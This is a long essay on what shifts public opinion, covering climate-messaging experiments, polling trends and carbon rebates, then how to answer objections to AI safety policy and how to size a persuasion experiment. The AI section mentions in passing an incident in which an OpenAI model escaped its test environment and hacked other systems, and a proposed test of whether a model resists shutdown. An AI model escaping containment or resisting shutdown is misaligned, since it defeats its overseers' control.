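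The evidence favours asking an individual objector for their main reservation and answering that one. Czarnek and colleagues provide the best support for this, but they tested an AI system with plenty of facts at hand, and a person without them may do worse. If the aim is to win support for a policy, it is also important to ask about that policy afterwards. Većkalov's message would look successful if people were asked only about scientific agreement, and alarming information would look successful if only shares were counted.

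All these experiments tried to change what people think without changing the policy. Someone who opposes a carbon tax because it would hurt poor households might drop the objection if the government returned the money to those households. An experiment could test this by giving some objectors a better argument for the original tax, offering others a revised tax, and comparing how many in each group would support the version they were offered.

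## What shifted climate opinion and policy outside experiments

Most of the experiments measured the effect of one message within a single session. Americans have also heard politicians, companies, scientists and campaigners argue about climate change for more than thirty years, and nobody controlled who heard what. Polls show how opinion moved over that time, but the causes are harder to identify because several possible ones usually changed together.

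### American opinion since 2001

Gallup regularly asks Americans whether rising temperatures are due more to pollution from human activities or to natural changes. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* compares the first answers with those from March 2026.

| Share who blame human activity | 2001 | 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 90% | +18 |
| Independents | 59% | 65% | +6 |
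| Republicans | 52% | 28% | −24 |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans has grown from 20 percentage points to 62. National opinion has moved much less. It rose from a low of 50% in 2010 to a high of 68% in 2017, and is now 64%. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, explain that growing belief and concern among Democrats offset the decline among Republicans.

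These polls sample different people each time, so they can't show how many individuals changed their minds. Some Republicans who accepted the science in 2001 may since have left the party, which would lower the Republican figure even if no one's view of the climate had changed.

The figures also depend on the question. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 adults in the same month as Gallup and found that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans blamed human activity, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*. Both figures are lower than Gallup's, probably because Pew also let respondents say that there was no solid evidence of warming or that they were not sure. But Pew's polls show the same recent trend as Gallup's. The national share blaming human activity has barely changed in a decade, and the party gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey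 since 2016.

Nearly all these questions are about denial. One exception is in *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026), a survey series that began in 2008. In April 2026, 48% of Americans agreed that new technologies can solve global warming without individuals making big changes in their lives, which is close to the technological optimism argument. Most of the other delay arguments have no comparable long record, so the studies of what moved opinion mainly explain belief in global warming and worry about it.

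### Comparing the possible causes

Worry has risen and fallen more quickly than belief. The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, according to *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, a Journalist's Resource article about a study with the same title.

In that study, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tried to explain such swings. They first had to combine 74 surveys that had asked different questions at irregular intervals. Their method compares each question only with other uses of the same question, then pools the changes into one index of concern for every quarter from 2002 to 2010. They then estimated an equation of this kind:

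concern = *a* + *b*₁ × leaders + *b*₂ × media + *b*₃ × economy + *b*₄ × weather + *b*₅ × science + … + remainder

Each *b* estimates how much concern changes with one factor when the others are held constant. Carmichael and Brulle later extended the period to 2013 and used a different statistical model in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (2017).

| Possible cause | 2012 study | 2017 study |
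|---|---|---|
| Signals from political leaders | Among the largest effects | Clear effect |
| State of the economy | Among the largest effects | Clear effect |
| Media coverage | Important, but largely a result of the two causes above | The same |
| Extreme weather | No effect | Some effect |
| Scientific information | Minimal effect | No effect |

The two strongest influences in the first study were calls for action by Democrats in Congress, which were associated with higher concern, and Republican votes against environmental measures, which were associated with lower concern. Brulle and Jenkins (2012), in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, add that most campaigning by advocacy groups made little difference. The exception was Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, which raised concern for about a year after its release in May 2006.

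Nine years of data provide only 36 quarters, which is not many for separating the effects of this many causes. After 2007, Republican opposition hardened and unemployment rose at almost the same time, so the equation cannot easily separate their contributions to the same fall in concern.

In a note to their 2012 paper, Brulle and colleagues report that when they added the previous quarter's concern to the equation, none of the other factors remained statistically significant. They left this adjustment out of their main results, citing statisticians who warn that it can hide real effects in data of this kind. They may be right, but concern may also mostly persist from one quarter to the next, and the study may be unable to show what changes it. The ranking of causes therefore depends partly on whether the equation includes the previous quarter's concern.

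#### Causes that work through other causes

The 2017 model, a path analysis, deals with a different problem. If leaders' speeches generate news stories and the stories worry people, an equation that holds news coverage constant will miss part of the leaders' influence. A path analysis adds it back. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation in leaders' statements increases coverage by 0.5, and a rise of one in coverage increases concern by 0.4. The influence that passes through the news is then:

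0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

The researchers have to decide beforehand whether politicians influence voters or the reverse. If politicians speak up because voters are already worried, the results will still show an effect of politicians on voters.

The result for weather has changed, which is a reason to treat it as unsettled. Gallup found that worry rose by at least five points in each of 2012, 2016 and 2017, the three years when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter. Three years are too few to rule out coincidence, and two of them fell around Donald Trump's first election. The 2012 study also doesn't rule out that a flood changes the minds of the people it hits, because a few thousand flooded households would hardly move a national average.

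Recent figures suggest that people can stay worried about global warming even when they hear less about it in the news. The share of Americans who say they hear about it in the media at least once a month has fallen 18 points from its peak, to 39%, according to Leiserowitz and colleagues. Yet 44% of Gallup's respondents worried a great deal in March 2026, close to the record of 46%. Gallup suggests that the Trump administration's reversal of climate policies may have kept concern high. If so, opinion was responding to policy, while campaigners usually hope for the reverse.

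### Did leaders lead?

One way to check whether politicians influence voters or follow them is to see whose views change first. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 polls and used software to find politicians' messages about climate change in news coverage. Republican skepticism tended to rise after *Democratic* politicians spoke in favour of climate science. Changes in opinion did not predict later changes in the messages, according to Big Think, so the politicians' messages seem to have changed first.

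This fits the earlier finding that Democrats' statements raised concern nationally. The same speech could worry Democrats and independents while making Republicans more doubtful, and the national index would show only the net effect.

But moving first doesn't prove causation. A climate bill might prompt Democratic speeches one month and advertisements against it the next, and the advertisements, not the speeches, could have changed Republican minds. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans saw a statement about the scientific consensus with a message from a Republican or a Democrat. The results supported their explanation, though reading one message in a survey is very different from hearing a party's position for twenty years.

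Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more skeptical of climate change but no more or less skeptical of evolution. If they doubted climate change because they distrusted science in general, their views on evolution should have followed the same pattern. Politicians argue about climate change far more than about evolution, so this is good evidence that political messages matter. It is weaker evidence about which messages matter, because conservatives who follow the news hear both parties, as well as commentators and advertisers.

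Another study gives reason to question how much the 2008 recession contributed to the fall in concern. Between 2008 and 2011, people's views shifted with the environmental voting record of their representative in Congress, according to a summary by NCEL, an association of environmentally minded state legislators. Comparing districts is useful because the whole country went through the recession together. But representatives also follow their voters, and a district that was turning against climate policy might have elected someone who voted that way.

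In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula argue that there is little evidence that the fossil fuel industry's misinformation reached the public directly in a meaningful way. George Marshall, who founded the charity Climate Outreach, replies that oil companies and think tanks supplied the arguments that filled the silence, and that a confident performer with a good story will usually beat a nervous scientist. They could both be right, because an argument can have a large effect by convincing a few hundred politicians, whose voters then follow them, even if hardly any voters read the think tank report it came from. Egan and Mullin describe the industry working with the conservative movement for decades to strengthen Republican opposition.

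### What goes with support for climate taxes and laws

A meta-analysis of 51 articles, covering 119,465 people in 33 countries, compared 15 possible predictors of support for climate taxes and laws. The table shows some of the correlations and the share of variation in support that each accounts for.

| Predictor | Correlation with support | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking the policy is fair | 0.65 | 42% |
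| Thinking it will work | 0.54 | 29% |
| Concern about climate change | 0.48 | 23% |
| Believing that people cause climate change | 0.23 | 5% |
| Trust | 0.23 | 5% |
| Right-wing politics | −0.18 | 3% |
| Knowledge about climate change | 0.14 | 2% |

Support for a policy was linked far more strongly to whether people thought it was fair than to how much they knew. The link was mostly with whether they thought it divided costs and benefits fairly among groups (0.73), and much less with whether they thought it was fair to them personally (0.17). This agrees with the experiments in which learning about the scientific consensus hardly changed support for action.

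Belief in human-caused climate change correlated more strongly with policy support in North America (0.61) than in Europe (0.17), where most of the data came from. Correcting a mistake about the science could therefore matter more in the United States than the average correlation suggests.

Like the surveys of delay beliefs, these correlations can't show whether the belief or the opposition came first. *Limiting support for environmental policies* (Bergquist, 2024) went further with an experiment on taxes and concluded that unfairness was a bigger barrier to support than cost or ineffectiveness.

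### When governments give the money back

Returning the revenue from a carbon tax to households is an obvious answer to the complaint that the tax hurts ordinary people, and Canada and Switzerland both tried it. In 2019, Canada introduced a federal tax of 20 Canadian dollars a tonne in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own. About 80% of households there received more in rebates than they paid in tax.

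Researchers questioned the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020. In Ontario, support for carbon pricing ended within two points of where it began. In Saskatchewan, it rose five points, but only to 32%. Party loyalty mattered much more than the money. In the final survey, 81% of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan favoured carbon pricing, compared with 13% of Conservatives.

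Only 55% of respondents in Ontario knew they had received the rebate. In Saskatchewan 75% knew, but the average guess at its size was $268, when the true average was $444. The government had paid it as a credit on income tax returns.

The Swiss rebate was even easier to miss. It was a discount of 5.35 francs a month on health insurance, and after more than ten years 85% of respondents didn't know they were getting it. The 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing* concludes that governments need to make the benefits more visible.

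Showing people their rebate may not be enough to raise support for a carbon tax, though. The researchers showed half of their respondents in Ontario and Saskatchewan a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate on it. Support did not change, and those who saw the mock-up became more likely to think that the tax cost them more than they got back. The shift was largest among Conservatives. In Switzerland, similar information raised support for the existing scheme by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not raise support for a higher tax. In June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised the tax.

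One explanation for the Canadian result is that the mock-up showed people what they received but not what they paid, so they could have imagined a large bill. The meta-analysis suggests another explanation, that a personal rebate figure helps people judge whether the policy is fair to them, while their support depends more on whether it seems fair to everyone. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Because the experiments tested information about a rebate, they can't show how much support the tax would have had without the rebate. Canada abolished the consumer tax in 2025.

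A policy can gain support once people experience it and notice its effects. *Designing Effective and Acceptable Road Pricing Schemes*, a study of a possible congestion charge in Geneva, points out that people tend to overestimate the drawbacks of environmental charges beforehand and underestimate the benefits, so support may increase once a charge is in place. Drivers can notice faster traffic more easily than Swiss taxpayers can notice their carbon tax rebate, which appears as a deduction on their health insurance bills.

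### What people think everyone else thinks

People may also hold back because they believe few others would join them. In a study published in 2024, the economist Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average, respondents guessed that only 43% of people in their country would.

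Respondents could say yes in the survey without paying anything. If many of them would not really pay, the lower guess might be closer to how people would behave, and the 26-point gap might not be a simple misunderstanding.

The same group tested a correction in the United States. They told some people the true share of Americans who try to fight global warming, or who think others should, and then asked all participants to divide a possible cash prize between themselves and a climate charity. Those who were told gave more. Because real money was at stake, this is better evidence than a stated intention, but people decided only once, shortly after reading the figure, so it doesn't show that they would change how they travel or vote.

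People have few chances in everyday life to correct a wrong guess. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 69% of Americans rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends, and only 17% hear people they know talk about it at least once a month.

### A weekend of discussion in Texas

Citizens' assemblies and similar meetings give people far more time to consider an issue than a survey does. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas each invited a random sample of customers to spend a weekend discussing future sources of power and questioning experts with different views. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method, called deliberative polling. On average across the eight meetings, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

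That is a far larger change than any message produced in the climate experiments. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending a weekend with people who all took the question seriously. Participants also only said what they would pay, without having to pay it.

The companies went on to invest in wind power, and in 1999 Texas passed a law requiring more renewable energy. Most Texans had not attended a meeting, so any influence the discussions had on the law came from showing companies and officials what informed customers might accept. Falling costs and plenty of wind also helped. Egan and Mullin report that by 2021 Texas was adding more than two and a half times as much clean energy capacity as California, which came second.

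### Policy without persuasion, and the reverse

The United States passed its largest climate law without winning over the opposition. In 2009, a bill to cap emissions needed some Republican votes to pass the House of Representatives because more than one in six Democrats opposed it, and it failed in the Senate the next year. In 2022, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy, with no Republican votes. Republican voters still ranked climate change last among the problems Pew asked about.

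Egan and Mullin attribute the different outcome largely to unity among Democrats. The party had lost seats in areas that depended on fossil fuels and gained seats in areas with more educated professionals. Campaigners had also shifted their effort from persuading doubtful politicians to mobilising people who were already concerned. Democrats used a budget procedure that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, and made concessions to Joe Manchin, a senator from coal-producing West Virginia, to secure that majority.

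Democratic voters had become much more concerned about climate change since 2009, which probably made it easier for their representatives to stay united behind the law. We can't tell from one law what would have happened if campaigners had spent the same effort on Republicans. A law with support from both parties might have lasted longer. In 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of the subsidies without a single Democratic vote.

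Some Republican politicians support useful measures for reasons other than climate change. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, committed billions of dollars to restoring wetlands and protecting the state from floods. At the same time, he blocked measures to cut emissions and avoided any mention of climate change. Insisting that he accept the science first might have lost the flood defences without changing his position.

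Majority support doesn't protect a policy either. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency overturned its finding that greenhouse gases endanger human health, which was the basis for federal regulation of them. Yet 74% of registered voters, including 45% of conservative Republicans, supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*.

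A poll can show that people favour a policy without showing what they would give up for it. In a survey of 5,000 voters around the 2024 presidential election, swing voters counted American efforts to fight climate change as a reason to support Kamala Harris, by a margin of 21 points (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). But Trump had large leads on inflation, the economy and immigration, which mattered more to these voters, and he won.

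## Answering an objection about AI and measuring the effect

Researchers have tested far fewer messages about AI than about climate change. Most of the AI messages they have tested are warnings about its dangers rather than replies to objections to a particular safety measure, so anyone choosing a reply still has to rely heavily on inference.

### A talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, and then took questions. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

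Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This makes the change look larger than it was, because the bands are so wide that the median can jump 20 points when only a few people change their answers. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer both times.

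| Knowledge of the subject beforehand | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Newcomers moved most. The experts moved only downwards, but that was two people.

The survey had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who hoped they would, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure. Forty others answered only the first survey. If unimpressed people were more likely to skip the second one, the average overstates the change. The organisers could have created a control group by holding the talk on two evenings, randomly assigning people to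 one or the other, and surveying everyone between the two talks.

The audience also didn't represent people who object to AI safety work well. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the survey had no questions about any particular policy.

### Randomized tests of messages about AI

In an American experiment with about 3,000 people in May 2024, some read a mock news article about AI's dangers, others read one about its benefits, and a control group read only a definition of AI. The article on dangers, which covered errors, surveillance and damage to education, lowered people's expectations of AI by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points. As in the climate experiments, beliefs changed much more than policy views.

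The experiment had a flaw that is easy to repeat. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so its hasty participants stayed in, and the three groups may no longer have been comparable.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's effect on the environment. Negative messages raised support for regulation and positive ones lowered it. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

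Neither experiment was about losing control of AI. The headlines that Hoes and Gilardi used did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Field's small test of longer texts could reliably detect only effects of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which would be enormous for a single reading. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* found that arguments for AI risk raised Americans' estimates of the risk only slightly, in a survey its author calls "small and scrappy".

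Campaigners have also run tests. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction came last of six themes. The paper concludes that extinction is a poor theme for engaging the public. But the ranking shows only which messages people prefer, not whether any of them changes minds, and the extinction messages might still do so despite coming last.

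Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. This suggests that a documented event can persuade people who distrust the messenger, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script and had no control group, so the incident may not explain the whole change.

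### Opinion after the September 2026 warnings

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction, and Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the risk above 10% within a decade. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that in a poll of 1,277 adults taken later that month, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August.

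That rise could be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, and if August's was similar, the margin for the difference between them is:

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found 73% of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had hardly changed since March, so there is little sign that the warnings made Americans much more worried. Even a clear jump would have been hard to attribute to the warnings, because OpenAI's escaped agents were also in the news.

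Most people already favour caution. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Support for putting safety first looks weaker when the question mentions losing to another country. Reuters found that 73% considered safe development more important for the United States than keeping its lead, while 23% put the lead first. In a Politico poll from the same month, 43% said it would be acceptable to fall behind other countries for the sake of safety and 37% preferred to take the risk, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. If those figures are right, more people sympathise with the China objection than the Reuters poll suggests.

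### Matching the reply to the disagreement

A good reply addresses what the person disputes. The table lists a reply for each kind of disagreement and how far experiments support it.

| What is in dispute | Reply | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast | Recent evidence and a dated prediction | Agree on a task that AI will or won't complete by next December | Experiments support giving evidence; nobody has tested the dated prediction |
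| A causal claim | A decisive test | Try to shut down a model that has a reason to resist | Inference |
| A value | A bargain | Put discrimination audits and catastrophe tests in one bill | Inference |
| Cost or fairness | A better policy design | Pay for start-ups' safety tests | Experiments show that design affects support, but not that it wins over objectors |
| A hidden interest | Disclosure | Ask every witness to list their funders | One experiment suggests it won't change beliefs |

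*Just the Facts* (2026) supports answering objections with evidence. It studied conversations between AI systems and people who believed conspiracy theories. The conversations worked much less well when the researchers told the AI system to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Halving the length of its replies did not detectably weaken the effect, and neither did telling people that it would try to persuade them. A person answering an objection can probably also be brief and open about their aim, provided they give facts. But conspiracy theories are usually about past events, and no fact available today can settle when superintelligence will arrive. An answer to an objection about a forecast therefore also needs a prediction that both people can check later.

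A test of a causal claim may be decisive in only one direction. If a model resists shutdown, the claim that people can always turn AI off is false. If it complies, the claim may still be false, because the model might behave differently outside the test. The two people should agree beforehand what each result would mean and how much it would change their minds.

Bargaining suits disputes over values because it doesn't require either person to change their mind. Engagious's first round is somewhat encouraging, because participants supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

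The best evidence on policy design comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI rules. The rules' features varied at random, so differences in support can be attributed to those features. People chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first. It mattered less whether governments or companies were in charge, or whether the rule was national or international. None of the features concerned who pays, though, so the study can't show whether an exemption would satisfy someone worried about start-ups. Even a sensible concession may win over hardly anyone, as happened with the Canadian carbon rebate.

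*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* describes an experiment in which someone disagreed with a scientist's claim. Participants' belief in the claim fell by 0.14 standard deviations when the person disagreeing had relevant expertise, but that person's conflict of interest made no significant difference. Voters and legislators should still know who is paying a witness, though disclosing the funding alone probably doesn't answer the witness's argument.

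### Climate replies that transfer badly

Consensus messaging is the clearest case, because AI researchers agree far less than climate scientists do. A campaigner's best figure is the 70% of AI researchers who want society to give safety research a higher priority.

Even a large majority can disappoint people who expected near-unanimity. *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen in which people were less supportive of environmental policies after reading that 80% of scientists agreed than after reading that 98% did. Telling people that 70% of researchers want more safety work might still help if they had assumed only a few did, so it makes sense to ask for their guess first.

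AI scientists are also less popular messengers. According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), Americans view them more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI science is causing unintended consequences. But people's politics predict their views of AI scientists less well than their views of climate scientists, so a message from AI scientists might divide the parties less.

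Messages about scientific consensus can increase support for AI as well as caution about it. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which such messages increased support for AI research. The effects were indirect. People who read the messages perceived more agreement among scientists, which made them more hopeful and more favourable towards AI.

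The usual inoculation against fake experts transfers badly too, because many prominent skeptics of AI risk, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, are real experts.

Conversations with AI systems did well against climate reservations, but when the subject is AI, the company that built the system may gain or lose from the law under discussion. Anyone using this method should say which company built the model, and people testing it could compare models from companies on opposite sides of a bill.

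### Answering the China objection

Suppose a bill would make developers wait three months for safety tests before releasing their most capable models. A legislator objects: "If our companies wait and China's don't, we hand the lead to a government that worries less about safety than we do. This bill makes the world more dangerous."

A poor reply would be, "That's what the AI lobby wants you to say. The tobacco companies stalled in exactly the same way." This accuses the legislator of bad faith without evidence and doesn't address what China would do. Listeners who were unsure about the objection will notice that nobody has answered it.

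A better reply begins with the part that is true:

> You're right that a long wait here could help a less careful developer elsewhere. So let's split the bill in two. We can now require our companies to report serious accidents and protect their models from theft, since that would hardly slow them. The three-month wait would start only when China requires the same wait for its own most capable models and each side can check that the other is complying. If China stops complying, our wait would lapse. We'd review both parts in a year, whether or not there's an agreement. Could you vote for that? If not, what would you change?

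The concession has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind, and also after their opponent had chosen it. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simple game, so they are weak evidence about how governments would behave. If falling behind does make people reckless, an American lead could also make Chinese developers less careful.

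Talk of a race may make an agreement harder. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such talk makes each power wary of limits that might restrain it more than its rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but warns that it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. The legislator could fairly respond that nobody in Washington can be sure of China's plans. The proposed terms don't require certainty, because the wait begins only if China accepts it.

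Their weak point is the promise that each side can check on the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats verification as an open research question. Without an answer, the three-month wait might never start, and the conditional bill could itself become a delay. The one-year review is meant to catch that. The bill could also fund work on verification, and the two countries could meanwhile share safety research, which requires less trust.

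Some people who raise the objection would probably welcome these terms. Engagious found that some conservative men feared China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and that most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Among the wider public, Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The bill in the reply might suit both publics, since each country would pass and enforce its own law.

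The legislator's answer shows what to discuss next. "China would cheat" is a causal claim, so the two could ask what kind of inspection would catch cheating. "I don't want foreigners inspecting our companies" is about values, so they would need to bargain, perhaps over checks that don't reveal trade secrets. "Three months is too expensive" is about cost, and a shorter test might solve the problem. If the legislator rejects every version, even the accident reports, concern about China no longer explains the legislator's position.

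### Measuring the effect

To find out whether the better reply works, a campaign could recruit people who hold the China objection and randomly assign half of them to read the reply. The rest would read something unrelated of about the same length. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned a similar comparison for a study of AI and jobs, in which the control group watches a video about an economic theorem. The campaign should use the same rules to remove careless participants from both groups.

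#### What to ask

The survey should ask about the objection, the danger and the bill separately, and could add a test with real money. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, a consensus message changed people's beliefs but did not make them more willing to donate.

Questions about the bill should mention its downsides, since support for safety fell so much when Politico's poll mentioned falling behind. It also helps to ask the question in more than one way. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, checked whether support for AI rules held when the wording changed.

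To separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the concession, the campaign could use four groups. Two would judge the original bill and two the conditional one, and only one group in each pair would read arguments for its bill. If the conditional bill is more popular even among people who read no arguments, the change in policy accounts for that difference.

Someone has to check a message's facts before testing it, because a test that measures only persuasion can't detect false claims. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) tested more than 1,000 videos on various topics by how much they increased support for Democrats. One of its sample scripts included the claim that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, called the claim false in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) and accused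 Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation". The survey could also include a question about whether the original bill would slow American developers, to check whether the reply misled people into denying a real delay.

#### How many people

The number needed in each group depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, *d*, measured in standard deviations:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. For an effect of 0.1:

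*n* = 2 × 7.84 / 0.01 = 1,568

That is about 1,570 people per group. The same formula gives 296 for an effect of 0.23, close to the 300 planned for *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on how distant policy risks feel.

| Smallest effect to detect | Equivalent change from 50% support | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 points | 390 |
| 0.1 | 5 points | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 points | 6,270 |
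| 0.04 | 2 points | 9,800 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires a sample four times the size. This matters when comparing two replies that both work, because the difference between them may be much smaller than the effect of either.

A follow-up a month later would need more people. In the climate conversations, at most 40% of the effect remained by then. If an effect of 0.1 faded to 0.04, the campaign would need 9,800 people per group to detect it. Some participants will also drop out. When Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation against false claims about elections, 5,432 people took the first survey and 4,385 (about 81%) took the second. At that rate, the campaign would have to start with about 1,950 people per group to finish with 1,570.

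The campaign would also have to find people who hold the China objection. In the Reuters poll, 23% of Americans put the lead first. If the same share holds the objection, the campaign would have to question about 17,000 people to fill two groups of 1,950.

Asking participants for their views a few days before they read anything would reduce that number. If their earlier and later answers correlate at *r*, adjusting for the earlier ones multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, about 800 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1, and the campaign would have to question about 8,600 people. An organization that can afford only 800 participants in total and no earlier survey can still look for an effect of 0.2. It should publish that limit beforehand, so that nobody mistakes an unclear result for proof that the reply failed.
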